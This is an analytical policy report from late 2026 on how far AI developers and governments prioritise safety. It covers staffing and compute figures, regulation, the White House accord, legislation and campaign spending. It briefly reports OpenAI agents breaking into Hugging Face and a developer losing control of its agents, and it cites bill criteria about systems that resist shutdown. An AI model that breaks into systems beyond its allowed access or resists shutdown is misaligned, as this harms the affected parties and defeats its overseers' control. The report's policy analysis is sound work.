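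Counts of safety staff can miss safety work done within product teams. If 1,000 engineers each spent a tenth of their time making products safer, that would equal the work of 100 full-time safety staff, but a search of LinkedIn might not identify any of them as safety staff. Anthropic's objection to the Glass.ai count is therefore reasonable, but it is a weaker excuse for giving no figure at all. In September the company worked out how its computing was split between safety and capability despite the same difficulty, and it could ask its staff to estimate how they split their time.

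The safety work a company does beyond what its business requires would be the best evidence of how much priority it gives to safety. A developer that cared only about profit would still try to stop its chatbot from insulting customers or leaking their data, but it would have less reason to study how to control systems much more capable than today's. Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a company's safety work it would have done for business reasons alone, and even the company's own managers may not know.

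Some critics would count very little of what developers call safety work. One reader of Finke's post claimed that none of the companies does any safety work that could prevent human extinction, and that disbanding their safety teams would therefore make the world slightly safer. By that standard, a company's safety share is zero no matter how many people and processors it assigns to the work. Few researchers would go that far, but the share of resources a company gives to safety doesn't show whether the work is effective.

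A company that keeps the same definition of safety from year to year can at least show whether its safety share is rising. Soni says Anthropic intends to publish its measurements regularly, so its second figure should be more informative than its first. Regular publication could encourage staff to describe more of their work as safety, which is one reason to have outsiders check how the company sorts its projects.

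The table lists the main measures, with the biggest weakness of each.

| Measure | Value | Date | Source | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | 373 of more than 11,000 (at most 3.4%) | March 2026 | Mint, from Glass.ai | Public profiles don't show what many people work on |
| Anthropic staff moved to safety and security | Dozens, then more than 100 | November 2026 | Mathur | The moves may be temporary |
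| Safety share of Anthropic's research computing | About 6% | July 13–20, 2026 | Soni | One week, under the company's own counting rule |
| Safety share of Anthropic's AI-driven research computing | About 12% | July 13–20, 2026 | Soni | Covers only part of the research |
| Extra computing for OpenAI's safety monitoring | About 20% | August 2026 | Constantin | A running cost, not research |
| Safety share of companies' published research | Rising at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, falling at Anthropic | 2016–2025 | Finke | Companies publish little of their capability research |
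| Safety share of papers at three conferences | 0.3%, then 8.3% | 2019 and 2026 | Language-model count of accepted papers | Mostly reflects researchers outside the developers |
| OpenAI's spending on research computing | About $5 billion | 2024 | Denain and Wu | Doesn't separate safety from capability |

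## What governments require and spend

Governments can give AI safety priority by passing laws or by spending money, and a government may do one without the other. The European Union can fine a frontier developer and order its model off the market. Britain has no such law, but since June 2025 it has promised £360 million to its safety institute. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law as of December 2, 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), although some states have their own AI laws.

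### What developers must do

| Place | What a frontier developer must do | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No general duty; six companies have promised controls and audits | Outside auditors who work with the companies | No penalty under the agreement |
| California | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | State officials | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
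| European Union | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
| United Kingdom | No general duty; developers agree to tests | The AI Security Institute | No penalty for refusing a test |
| China | Pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the public | The Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service |

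The EU's AI Act has the largest fines. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that could cause large-scale harm, which it presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The EU has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. A company with €20 billion in annual sales could be fined €600 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million would matter little to a company that size, although the bad publicity might cost it more.

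In 2026 the EU also postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or later. The delay mainly affects protection against unfair or faulty decisions, so it is weak evidence about the EU's commitment to AI safety in the narrow sense.

China checks chatbots before the public can use them, which neither the EU nor California does. But its 2023 rules for generative AI are largely about what content the systems may produce, including political content. A government can control AI strictly without giving much priority to preventing accidents or loss of control.

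Britain relies on cooperation from developers. Its AI Security Institute has agreements with the major frontier developers and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2026). In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

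These arrangements have given the institute access, but no British law stops a company from releasing a model that does badly in the institute's tests. In a May 2026 debate recorded by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. She pointed out that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Her example involves a different harm from the ones the institute was mainly set up to study, but it illustrates that when tests have no legal force, it is up to the company to act on the results. The government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill for frontier models.

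### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of oversight that the companies promised:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
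- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. The companies will meet to work out standards themselves, so for now two of them could commission very different audits and both keep their promise. The four layers don't include publishing the auditor's findings, so outsiders might know that an audit had taken place without learning what it found.

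The accord probably adds the most at companies that had promised the least. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to embedded evaluators, whereas xAI had failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index two months earlier. Appointing a competent auditor and giving it proper access would be a real change for xAI.

In June, Trump had ordered another voluntary scheme, under which developers could let the government examine frontier models before their public release. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sees the September accord as a move in the opposite direction, towards what Trump called "self-policing". The accord leaves room for laws later, stating that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

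In early September, JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said that the only protections in the United States were "completely voluntary" and that no agency could investigate serious AI incidents, according to Common Dreams. He was right that federal rules for frontier models were voluntary, but California's AI law had been in force since January, and New York's law for frontier developers takes effect in January 2027. The administration's Super Intelligence Force has since told an official to set up incident reporting, but that does not by itself give an agency the power to investigate.

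### How the White House has treated state laws

The administration has worked against some state bills that would have imposed duties on frontier developers. Utah's HB 286, proposed in 2026 by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Employees who exposed problems would have gained the right to sue.

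The bill passed a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died there (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Seven months later, Trump signed the accord. The bill and the accord both dealt with controls at frontier developers, but the accord left out the parts of the bill that would have let people outside a company find out what was happening inside it: the published plans, the deadline for reporting incidents and the right to sue.

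The Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws extends beyond Utah. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with laws it considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2025, however, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

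There is a serious argument for a single standard. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, warns that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. Some online-safety laws, for example, require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do it. The argument is much weaker for frontier safety laws like HB 286, because no small business trains models with 10²⁶ calculations, and the bill's heaviest duties applied only to companies earning at least $500 million a year.

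### What Britain spends

In June 2025 the British government gave £2 billion to its AI Opportunities Action Plan. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that £240 million of this, or 12%, was for the AI Security Institute, which works on AI safety. Up to £500 million was for a Sovereign AI Unit that supports British AI companies.

The £240 million comes to £80 million a year if it covers three years, like the department's day-to-day budgets in that spending review, or £60 million a year if it covers four, like its investment budgets. The department's budget memorandum for 2026–27 (DSIT, 2026) includes a £150.3 million budget increase for its Digital Economy Unit, mainly to expand public computing for AI research and invest in AI start-ups. That one-year increase is about twice the institute's average annual funding under the 2025 settlement.

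The balance shifted a little towards safety in autumn 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, 50% more than in the 2025 settlement. The Treasury did not say over how many years it would spend the money. The same announcement added £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, but Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the Budget itself gave the Sovereign AI Unit an additional £140 million. The two figures may cover different things. In either case, promised funding for the institute rose faster:

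- if the addition was £60 million, the institute now has 64p for every £1 promised to sovereign AI;
- if it was £140 million, the institute has 56p;
- before the autumn, it had 48p.

These ratios depend on what counts as promoting AI. The minister in the House of Lords put the government's investment in sovereign AI at £1.6 billion, which included £1.1 billion for a plan to develop AI hardware. With the hardware plan and the new money included, the institute's £360 million is about a fifth of the money for sovereign AI. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* also gives a figure of £1.6 billion, but this is what UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, plans to spend on AI over four years. Adding the two figures might count some money twice.

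It is just as unclear what counts as safety spending. The Treasury listed £415 million under the heading "AI Security", of which £120 million (29%) was for the institute. The rest was £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in computer systems. A laboratory that detects new diseases is useful if someone designs a virus with AI, but it is just as useful in a natural outbreak. The Budget's £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, fits the narrow definition of AI safety much better.

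OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models, up to twice the £100 million the government will spend on it. The credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value. They will let scientists do more with public money, but a government laboratory that protects people from AI-enabled threats will also depend on two of the companies whose models might contribute to those threats.

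The AI Security Institute has just over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT. That is close to the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found at Anthropic in March 2026, but the institute has to examine models from many developers. At $1.30 to the pound, its original funding of £60–80 million a year is about 2% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Testing a model costs much less than developing one, so the institute doesn't need a comparable budget, but it has to compete with these companies for specialists.

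### Whether budgets understate priority

A small public budget does not prove that a government gives safety little priority, because a law can make companies pay. Consider a developer that spends $5 billion a year on research computing. If a law made it spend an amount equal to 2% of that on independent testing, the result would be

0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million

of testing a year at one company, about as much as Britain's institute received on average under the 2025 settlement. The government's budget would show only the cost of the officials who enforced the law.

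Some legal powers would cost even less. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the secretary of commerce suspend a developer's work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A single order could delay a product worth billions of dollars, and the power would cost almost nothing in years when nobody used it.

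The objection is strongest for the EU, where the AI Act requires companies to do much of the safety work at their own expense. It is weak for Britain, which funds expert testers but doesn't require frontier developers to give them access. It hardly applies to the American federal government, since no general law shifts the cost of safety to companies. The accord may lead companies to spend more on auditors, but they decide how much.

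Governments also need staff who can enforce the law. To use the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, officials would have to recognise an imminent catastrophe, probably from technical evidence held by the developer. A government with no experts would have to rely on the company's assessment or act on suspicion. Staff and legal powers are therefore more useful together, and a government with only one of them may get much less safety than its budget or laws suggest.

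The available estimates are not much use for working out what regulation costs companies. In one, reported by Broadband Breakfast, the chief economist of the trade association CCIA calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures passed 131 in 2025 alone, so it doesn't show what a frontier developer would pay to follow a safety law.

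Budgets can also make a government look more committed to safety than it is, because they don't show when it opposes safety legislation. The White House spent almost nothing on writing to Utah, but its opposition helped stop a bill that would have applied to some of the world's largest AI companies.

### National aims and what the public wants

The American government puts leadership in AI first. When Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October, he said it would ensure that the United States "continues to lead the World". In the AP-NORC poll a few days earlier, American adults rated human control of AI a much higher priority than innovation or competition with China.

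The administration acknowledged more danger from AI as 2026 went on. In February it opposed a state law on safety plans and incident reports, in June it ordered voluntary checks of new models, and by October it had signed an accord on audits and asked the Super Intelligence Force for a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The report is due 120 days after the announcement, around the beginning of February 2027. None of these steps requires developers to do anything, whereas most adults in Quinnipiac's September poll supported mandatory safety standards even if they slowed development.

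Competition with China is the usual reason for avoiding such rules, but the administration has not always put staying ahead first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. In November the department began to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. A government that considered the race too close for safety rules would have good reason to be more careful about selling chips to its rival, although the administration could argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

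Britain also puts growth first. "Growth and Prosperity" is the first of four aims in DSIT's budget memorandum, and "Technology You Can Trust" is the last. The order may not be a ranking, but the annual report better shows what the department monitors. Its only key indicator for trustworthy technology is the share of adults who have recently encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online. None of the department's ten principal risks at the end of March 2026 was about harm from advanced AI, although most were about threats to its own work.

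The 2026 Budget presented safety as a condition for growth, saying that the country could realise AI's opportunities only if the technology was "trusted and secure". This fits public opinion better than choosing innovation over safety. But the British had the strongest preference for safety over innovation in the seven-country experiment, and Britain has shifted its spending towards safety without making a similar change to its laws on frontier AI.

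### From audits to a ban on superintelligence

Bills in Congress go much further than the accord. The most likely to pass may be the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations to carry out safety assessments, undergo independent audits and report incidents. In return, the original version would have protected developers from stricter state laws by stopping states from adding their own duties in several of these areas.

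On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law does. It would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

Other members of Congress have proposed different methods. Crowell & Moring lists a bill by Democrat Ted Lieu that would require companies to stay able to shut down their systems, and let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy want people to be able to sue when AI agents hack into computer systems. Such a law could change developers' behaviour without a large agency, because victims would do much of the enforcement. But it would work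 only after the harm had happened, and only if the developer could afford to pay for it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the most far-reaching of the proposals. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the bill's supporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

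How much the bill would ban depends on its definition of superintelligence, which accounts describe differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The Los Angeles Times describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. Crowell & Moring mentions more specific criteria, such as the ability to speed up AI research, break into secure systems and keep running despite attempts to shut it down.

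These differences matter because some existing models meet parts of the definition. Anthropic's models speed up its research, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The ban could apply to products that companies already sell if a system only has to meet one criterion, but it might not apply to anything yet if a system has to meet all of them.

Opinion polls suggest that most voters want more than the accord and less than a ban. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban on more powerful AI, and preferred the ban to no regulation. The FRONTIER Act is closer to that preference than the accord or the Sanders–Casar bill. The minority of adults in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted companies to stop for now might well support the Sanders–Casar bill's pause, but not necessarily its permanent ban.

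Concern in Congress is spreading beyond the sponsors of these bills. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write legislation and investigate incidents. But the AI-related measures that seemed closest to passing at the end of the year addressed problems other than safety. The Senate voted 73 to 25 in November to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect consumers from the cost of powering data centers, and House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill.

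Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 will have to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support them. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted. Even with every Democrat in favour, that would require up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

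## Why concern does or does not turn into priority

In the United States, most concern about AI does not lead to a law or a budget, mainly because few people choose a candidate based on AI and a determined minority can block a federal bill. Inside companies, worried employees have changed some decisions, but managers weigh these worries against the fear of falling behind.

### From a worried voter to a law

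For one person's worry to end up in a federal law that works, roughly five things have to happen:

1. The worry affects how people vote, or politicians believe that it will.
2. Candidates differ on AI, so that a vote can favour one position over another.
3. The winners spend some of their limited time on the issue.
4. A bill gets through both chambers of Congress and past the president.
5. Officials have the money, powers and knowledge to enforce it.

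Opposition to data centers shows how quickly people can get results when they can act through local governments and ballots. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* reports that more than 500 local jurisdictions had approved bans or moratoriums before the midterms of November 3, 2026. Opponents then won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Mills (2026) in Newsweek's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Voters approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them.

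In these contests people could vote on the data center itself, without weighing it against a candidate's views on taxes or health care. A town can also refuse a data center on its own authority, but it can't set safety tests for a model that a company trains in another state. People who fear losing control of AI therefore have no comparable local decision to influence.

Most opponents of data centers were not thinking about AI safety. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, a Talking Points Memo article by survey researchers, describes their August 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed data centers in their own community. Asked to explain their views, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

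### Whether AI decided any race

Exit polls seem to conflict on how much AI mattered in the midterms. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in the NBC News exit poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. But the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that only 1% of voters named AI as the issue that drove their vote, the lowest share for any option.

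The question wording probably explains most of the difference. A voter could call data centers, fuel prices and corruption all crucial, but Cygnal apparently asked for the main reason. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

If just 1% of voters switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin would change by 2 points, which could decide a close race. That is far too little to explain the result in South Carolina, where Democrat Annie Andrews beat Republican senator Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024, so if the same people had voted both times, at least 9% of them would have had to switch.

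The Ohio Senate race is a more plausible example. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned that data centers were hurting Senator Jon Husted more than anything else in his race, and he lost to Sherrod Brown. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott once promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development". He later said the state would stop issuing new permits for data centers, but he lost to Gina Hinojosa, who told voters the halt was "in name only".

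However, Democrats also won in many other places, and voters' main concerns were the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. The August survey found that people who opposed data centers were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. But some voters may have liked a Democrat first and then adopted the candidate's view of data centers. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed having a data center nearby and still voted mainly for Republicans.

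A stronger test would compare the swing to Democrats in places where data centers were a campaign issue with the swing in similar places where they weren't. For now, it is plausible that AI helped the Democrats in Ohio and a few other states, but the polls don't show that it decided any race.

Politicians may act without waiting for such a test, because the first step only requires them to believe that voters care. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending (quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). If they think Husted lost his seat because of data centers, they may act on that belief whether or not it is true.

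### What the campaign money bought

Another explanation is that a well-organised industry outspends a public whose worries are widespread but unorganised. Most of the AI money in the midterms came through two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In the table below, the figures for federal candidates come from two pages of Citation Needed's campaign-finance tracker, *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, and the last two rows come from NDTV Profit.

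| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($50 million), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Anthropic and its staff |
| Spending for or against federal candidates | $37.3 million in 50 races, by November 22 | $23.3 million in 14 races, by October 22 |
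| Total midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future spent 60% more than Public First by the first measure, but Public First spent more by the second. The tracker counts only independent expenditures, such as advertisements and mailings that support or oppose a named federal candidate. The larger totals presumably include state races, advertisements about issues and payments to other groups. Opponents of strict regulation did not vastly outspend the other side by either measure.

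But Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that half of the $80 million raised by Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, came from Anthropic rather than from small donations by worried citizens. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's gifts on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Leading the Future depended on even fewer donors. Its federal filing (2026) shows that it received $25 million from January to March, exactly what Andreessen and Horowitz together gave that February. The researcher Molly White told Michigan Public, in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), that the contest mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

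The most expensive race was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, which took $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law for frontier developers. Public First spent considerably more to support him, but he lost. The industry's money may have helped to defeat him, but Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

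The money may have been meant to warn other politicians, but it also provoked a reaction. At the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days. Its organisers attributed this to a backlash against pro-AI spending (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Greg Brockman dropped a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected. By late October, only 5% of the direct spending by AI groups had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future and a related group then spent about $5 million on Graham's losing campaign in South Carolina.

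The networks' win records are weak evidence of their influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its help. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much backing favourites can inflate a success rate. Candidates backed by the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

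Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later endorsed state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. Political Bytes (2026), a site that summarises political news, reported in February that both networks mostly ran advertisements about immigration and health care rather than AI. They apparently thought those subjects would sway more voters.

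Money is probably more effective at stopping laws than at deciding elections. A bill has to pass the House and the Senate and avoid a veto, so opponents can stop it at any one of these stages. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made a similar point after the election when he said that AI regulation needed 60 votes in the Senate. Companies can also lobby legislators directly, which campaign spending figures don't include. If Congress passed a strict law for frontier developers over the industry's objections, that would be strong evidence against this explanation. The failure of Utah's bill doesn't settle whether money stops laws, because the White House openly opposed the bill, and its opposition may have been enough without help from donors.

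### Party ownership and expertise

Neither party is widely seen as better on AI, as Democrats are on the environment. In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, the most common answer to which party would handle AI better was "neither." Parties have less reason to prioritize an issue if voters won't give them credit for acting on it.

But an issue without an owner can also be easier to legislate on. Jacobson and colleagues found this in a study of AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022. Supporters could attach a bill to whichever policy area was least likely to divide the parties, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". For example, they could present a rule about algorithms as a matter of insurance pricing rather than racial justice. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they can't show how often the tactic failed. Rules for frontier developers are also harder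 to present as a minor change to insurance rules.

Some Democrats now claim AI as their issue, and Representative Greg Casar wants protection from "AI billionaires" to be a top priority for the House majority. The new Congress will show whether AI legislation stalled mainly because no party owned the issue. If so, the House is likely to pass a major AI bill soon. But if the lack of an owner was an advantage, Democrats may find it harder to win the few Republican votes they need in the Senate.

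A shortage of expertise, which officials do complain of, is a weaker explanation for the lack of laws. Britain has a well-staffed safety institute but no law for frontier models, while California and New York passed laws without such an institute. A lack of expertise probably makes laws worse and harder to enforce, but it has not stopped legislators from passing them.

### From a worried employee to a company's budget

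An employee worried about AI safety has fewer people to persuade than a voter does, but more to lose. The employee can press managers, speak in public or resign. For safety to become a priority, managers have to take people, processors or time away from other work, and keep doing so when a rival releases a better product.

OpenAI's staff got Brockman to withdraw his donation. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also gave more than $2 million of their own money to the Public First super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). One donor, Jan Leike, who used to co-lead OpenAI's superalignment team and now works at Anthropic, gave $400,000.

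Many worried employees stay in their jobs. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of frontier developers, which the Czech technology site SMARTmania summarises. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight.

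Both choices are reasonable, but either can leave a company's priorities unchanged. If everyone who is worried leaves, nobody is left to object, and if everyone stays for Nanda's reason, the company gets good safety researchers without having to slow down. (The interviews can't show how common either view is, because Palisade found people through its own contacts and many of them worked on safety teams.)

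Customers have less influence. They benefit from a more capable model themselves, while any large-scale harm would fall on everyone. They also can't easily tell whether a developer's safeguards work. A cautious company may also lose customers to cheaper models that anyone can download.

Investors mostly want growth. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, written for Axios, Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and argues that frontier developers must outpace their competitors to profit from that spending. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a delay, which suggests that investors are not the main obstacle to prioritizing safety, though one day of trading is weak evidence. Investors may also worry about lawsuits and accidents, which caution could prevent.

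### Why each developer continues

Developers usually explain their pace by pointing to their rivals. The table shows the problem for two companies, A and B, that can each slow down or continue. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for a company, considering its profits, influence and safety.

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
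| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing down. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by slowing down. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B. So they both continue and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

With these numbers, trust doesn't solve the problem, because A would continue even if it were certain that B would slow down. A penalty could solve it. If a law took 1.5 points from each company that continued, A would do better by slowing down whatever B did. It would get 3 instead of 2.5 if B slowed down, and 1 instead of 0.5 if B continued. The same is true for B, so both companies would slow down.

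The numbers may be wrong, however. A company that fears losing control of its own models might not value being far ahead so highly. Suppose that continuing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4, and that A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*. A should then slow down if

3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is greater than 2/3. In this version trust matters a great deal, because each company wants to slow down if it is confident enough that the other will. Outside evaluators who could confirm that both had slowed down might be enough. Amodei's proposals for embedded evaluators and shared limits would therefore work much better if companies are in this second situation than if they are in the first.

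Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies overestimate how far the problem is purely one of coordination, and that they could stop unilaterally, according to SMARTmania. In the first table, a company that stops while its rival continues gets 1 instead of 2, so it loses something by stopping but is still able to stop.

Irving's objection is strongest against leaders who say AI might kill everyone. He puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. A company that took even a much smaller risk seriously could deduct points from the value of continuing to reflect its own contribution to that risk. If it deducted more than 1 point, it would stop whatever its rival did, without the need for a government penalty.

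The usual reply, which Jared Kaplan has given, is that stopping alone helps nobody if rivals carry on. Whether this is true depends on how many rivals are close behind and whether some of them would slow down too. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can act alone for a short time, but it is little evidence of what would happen if one stopped for a year. A company that had a long, secure lead and still refused to slow down would be evidence against the rivalry explanation. No developer has such a lead now, which makes the explanation hard to refute and convenient for the companies.

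### Competition with China

Governments can make the same argument about one another. In September 2026 Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and said again that he would not slow the technology down. Agreeing to slow down is even harder for two governments than for two companies, because neither government can easily inspect the other's data centers and no court can enforce an agreement between them.

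Fear of losing to China doesn't seem to be the White House's main reason for avoiding regulation. If it were, the White House should object most to the rules that would slow American developers most, but it opposed the Utah bill, whose duties would hardly have delayed a model. It also approved chip sales to Chinese buyers. China itself checks chatbots before their release, so it evidently accepts some delay for the sake of control.

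The explanation is more convincing for long pauses and bans, which could give a rival time to catch up. Even for those measures, it would look weak if the two countries agreed on limits that each could verify and the American government still refused to impose them at home.

### What explains the timing when action followed

Some concern led to action in 2025 and 2026. Public opinion, incidents, employees and commercial interest all put pressure on governments and companies, but not all at the same time, so the order of events helps to separate them as explanations.

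Persistent legislators are a more likely cause of the state laws than the summer's break-ins or a rise in public worry, helped by Democratic control of the legislature and governorship in both states. The laws came before the break-ins. California's took effect in January 2026, and Bores had already co-written New York's before Leading the Future attacked him for it. Pew's measure of public worry had hardly changed since 2023. Public concern probably made it safer for legislators to act without determining when they did.

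The election gave mixed evidence on whether writing such laws helps a politician's career. Bores lost, but Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's, both won House seats with Public First's help.

Incidents best explain what OpenAI did. Its pauses in August and September each came within weeks of an incident, while public worry barely changed. The share of Americans who wanted the federal government to focus on AI rose, but mostly after the first pause. Employees also mattered, since their concerns led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. They may have been why incidents led to decisions and not just better publicity.

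Anthropic's actions in the autumn are harder to explain. Amodei's September essay followed the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so pressure from incidents and staff may have prompted it. But he could have been planning the essay for months, and he says no incident prompted the November delay.

Commercial interest can't explain the timing on its own, because Anthropic wanted to make money before the autumn too. But by November it had just gone public, so it could better afford to wait, and a reputation for caution may have become more valuable after a rival lost control of its agents. If so, commercial interest and concern both favored the delay, and we can't tell which mattered more.

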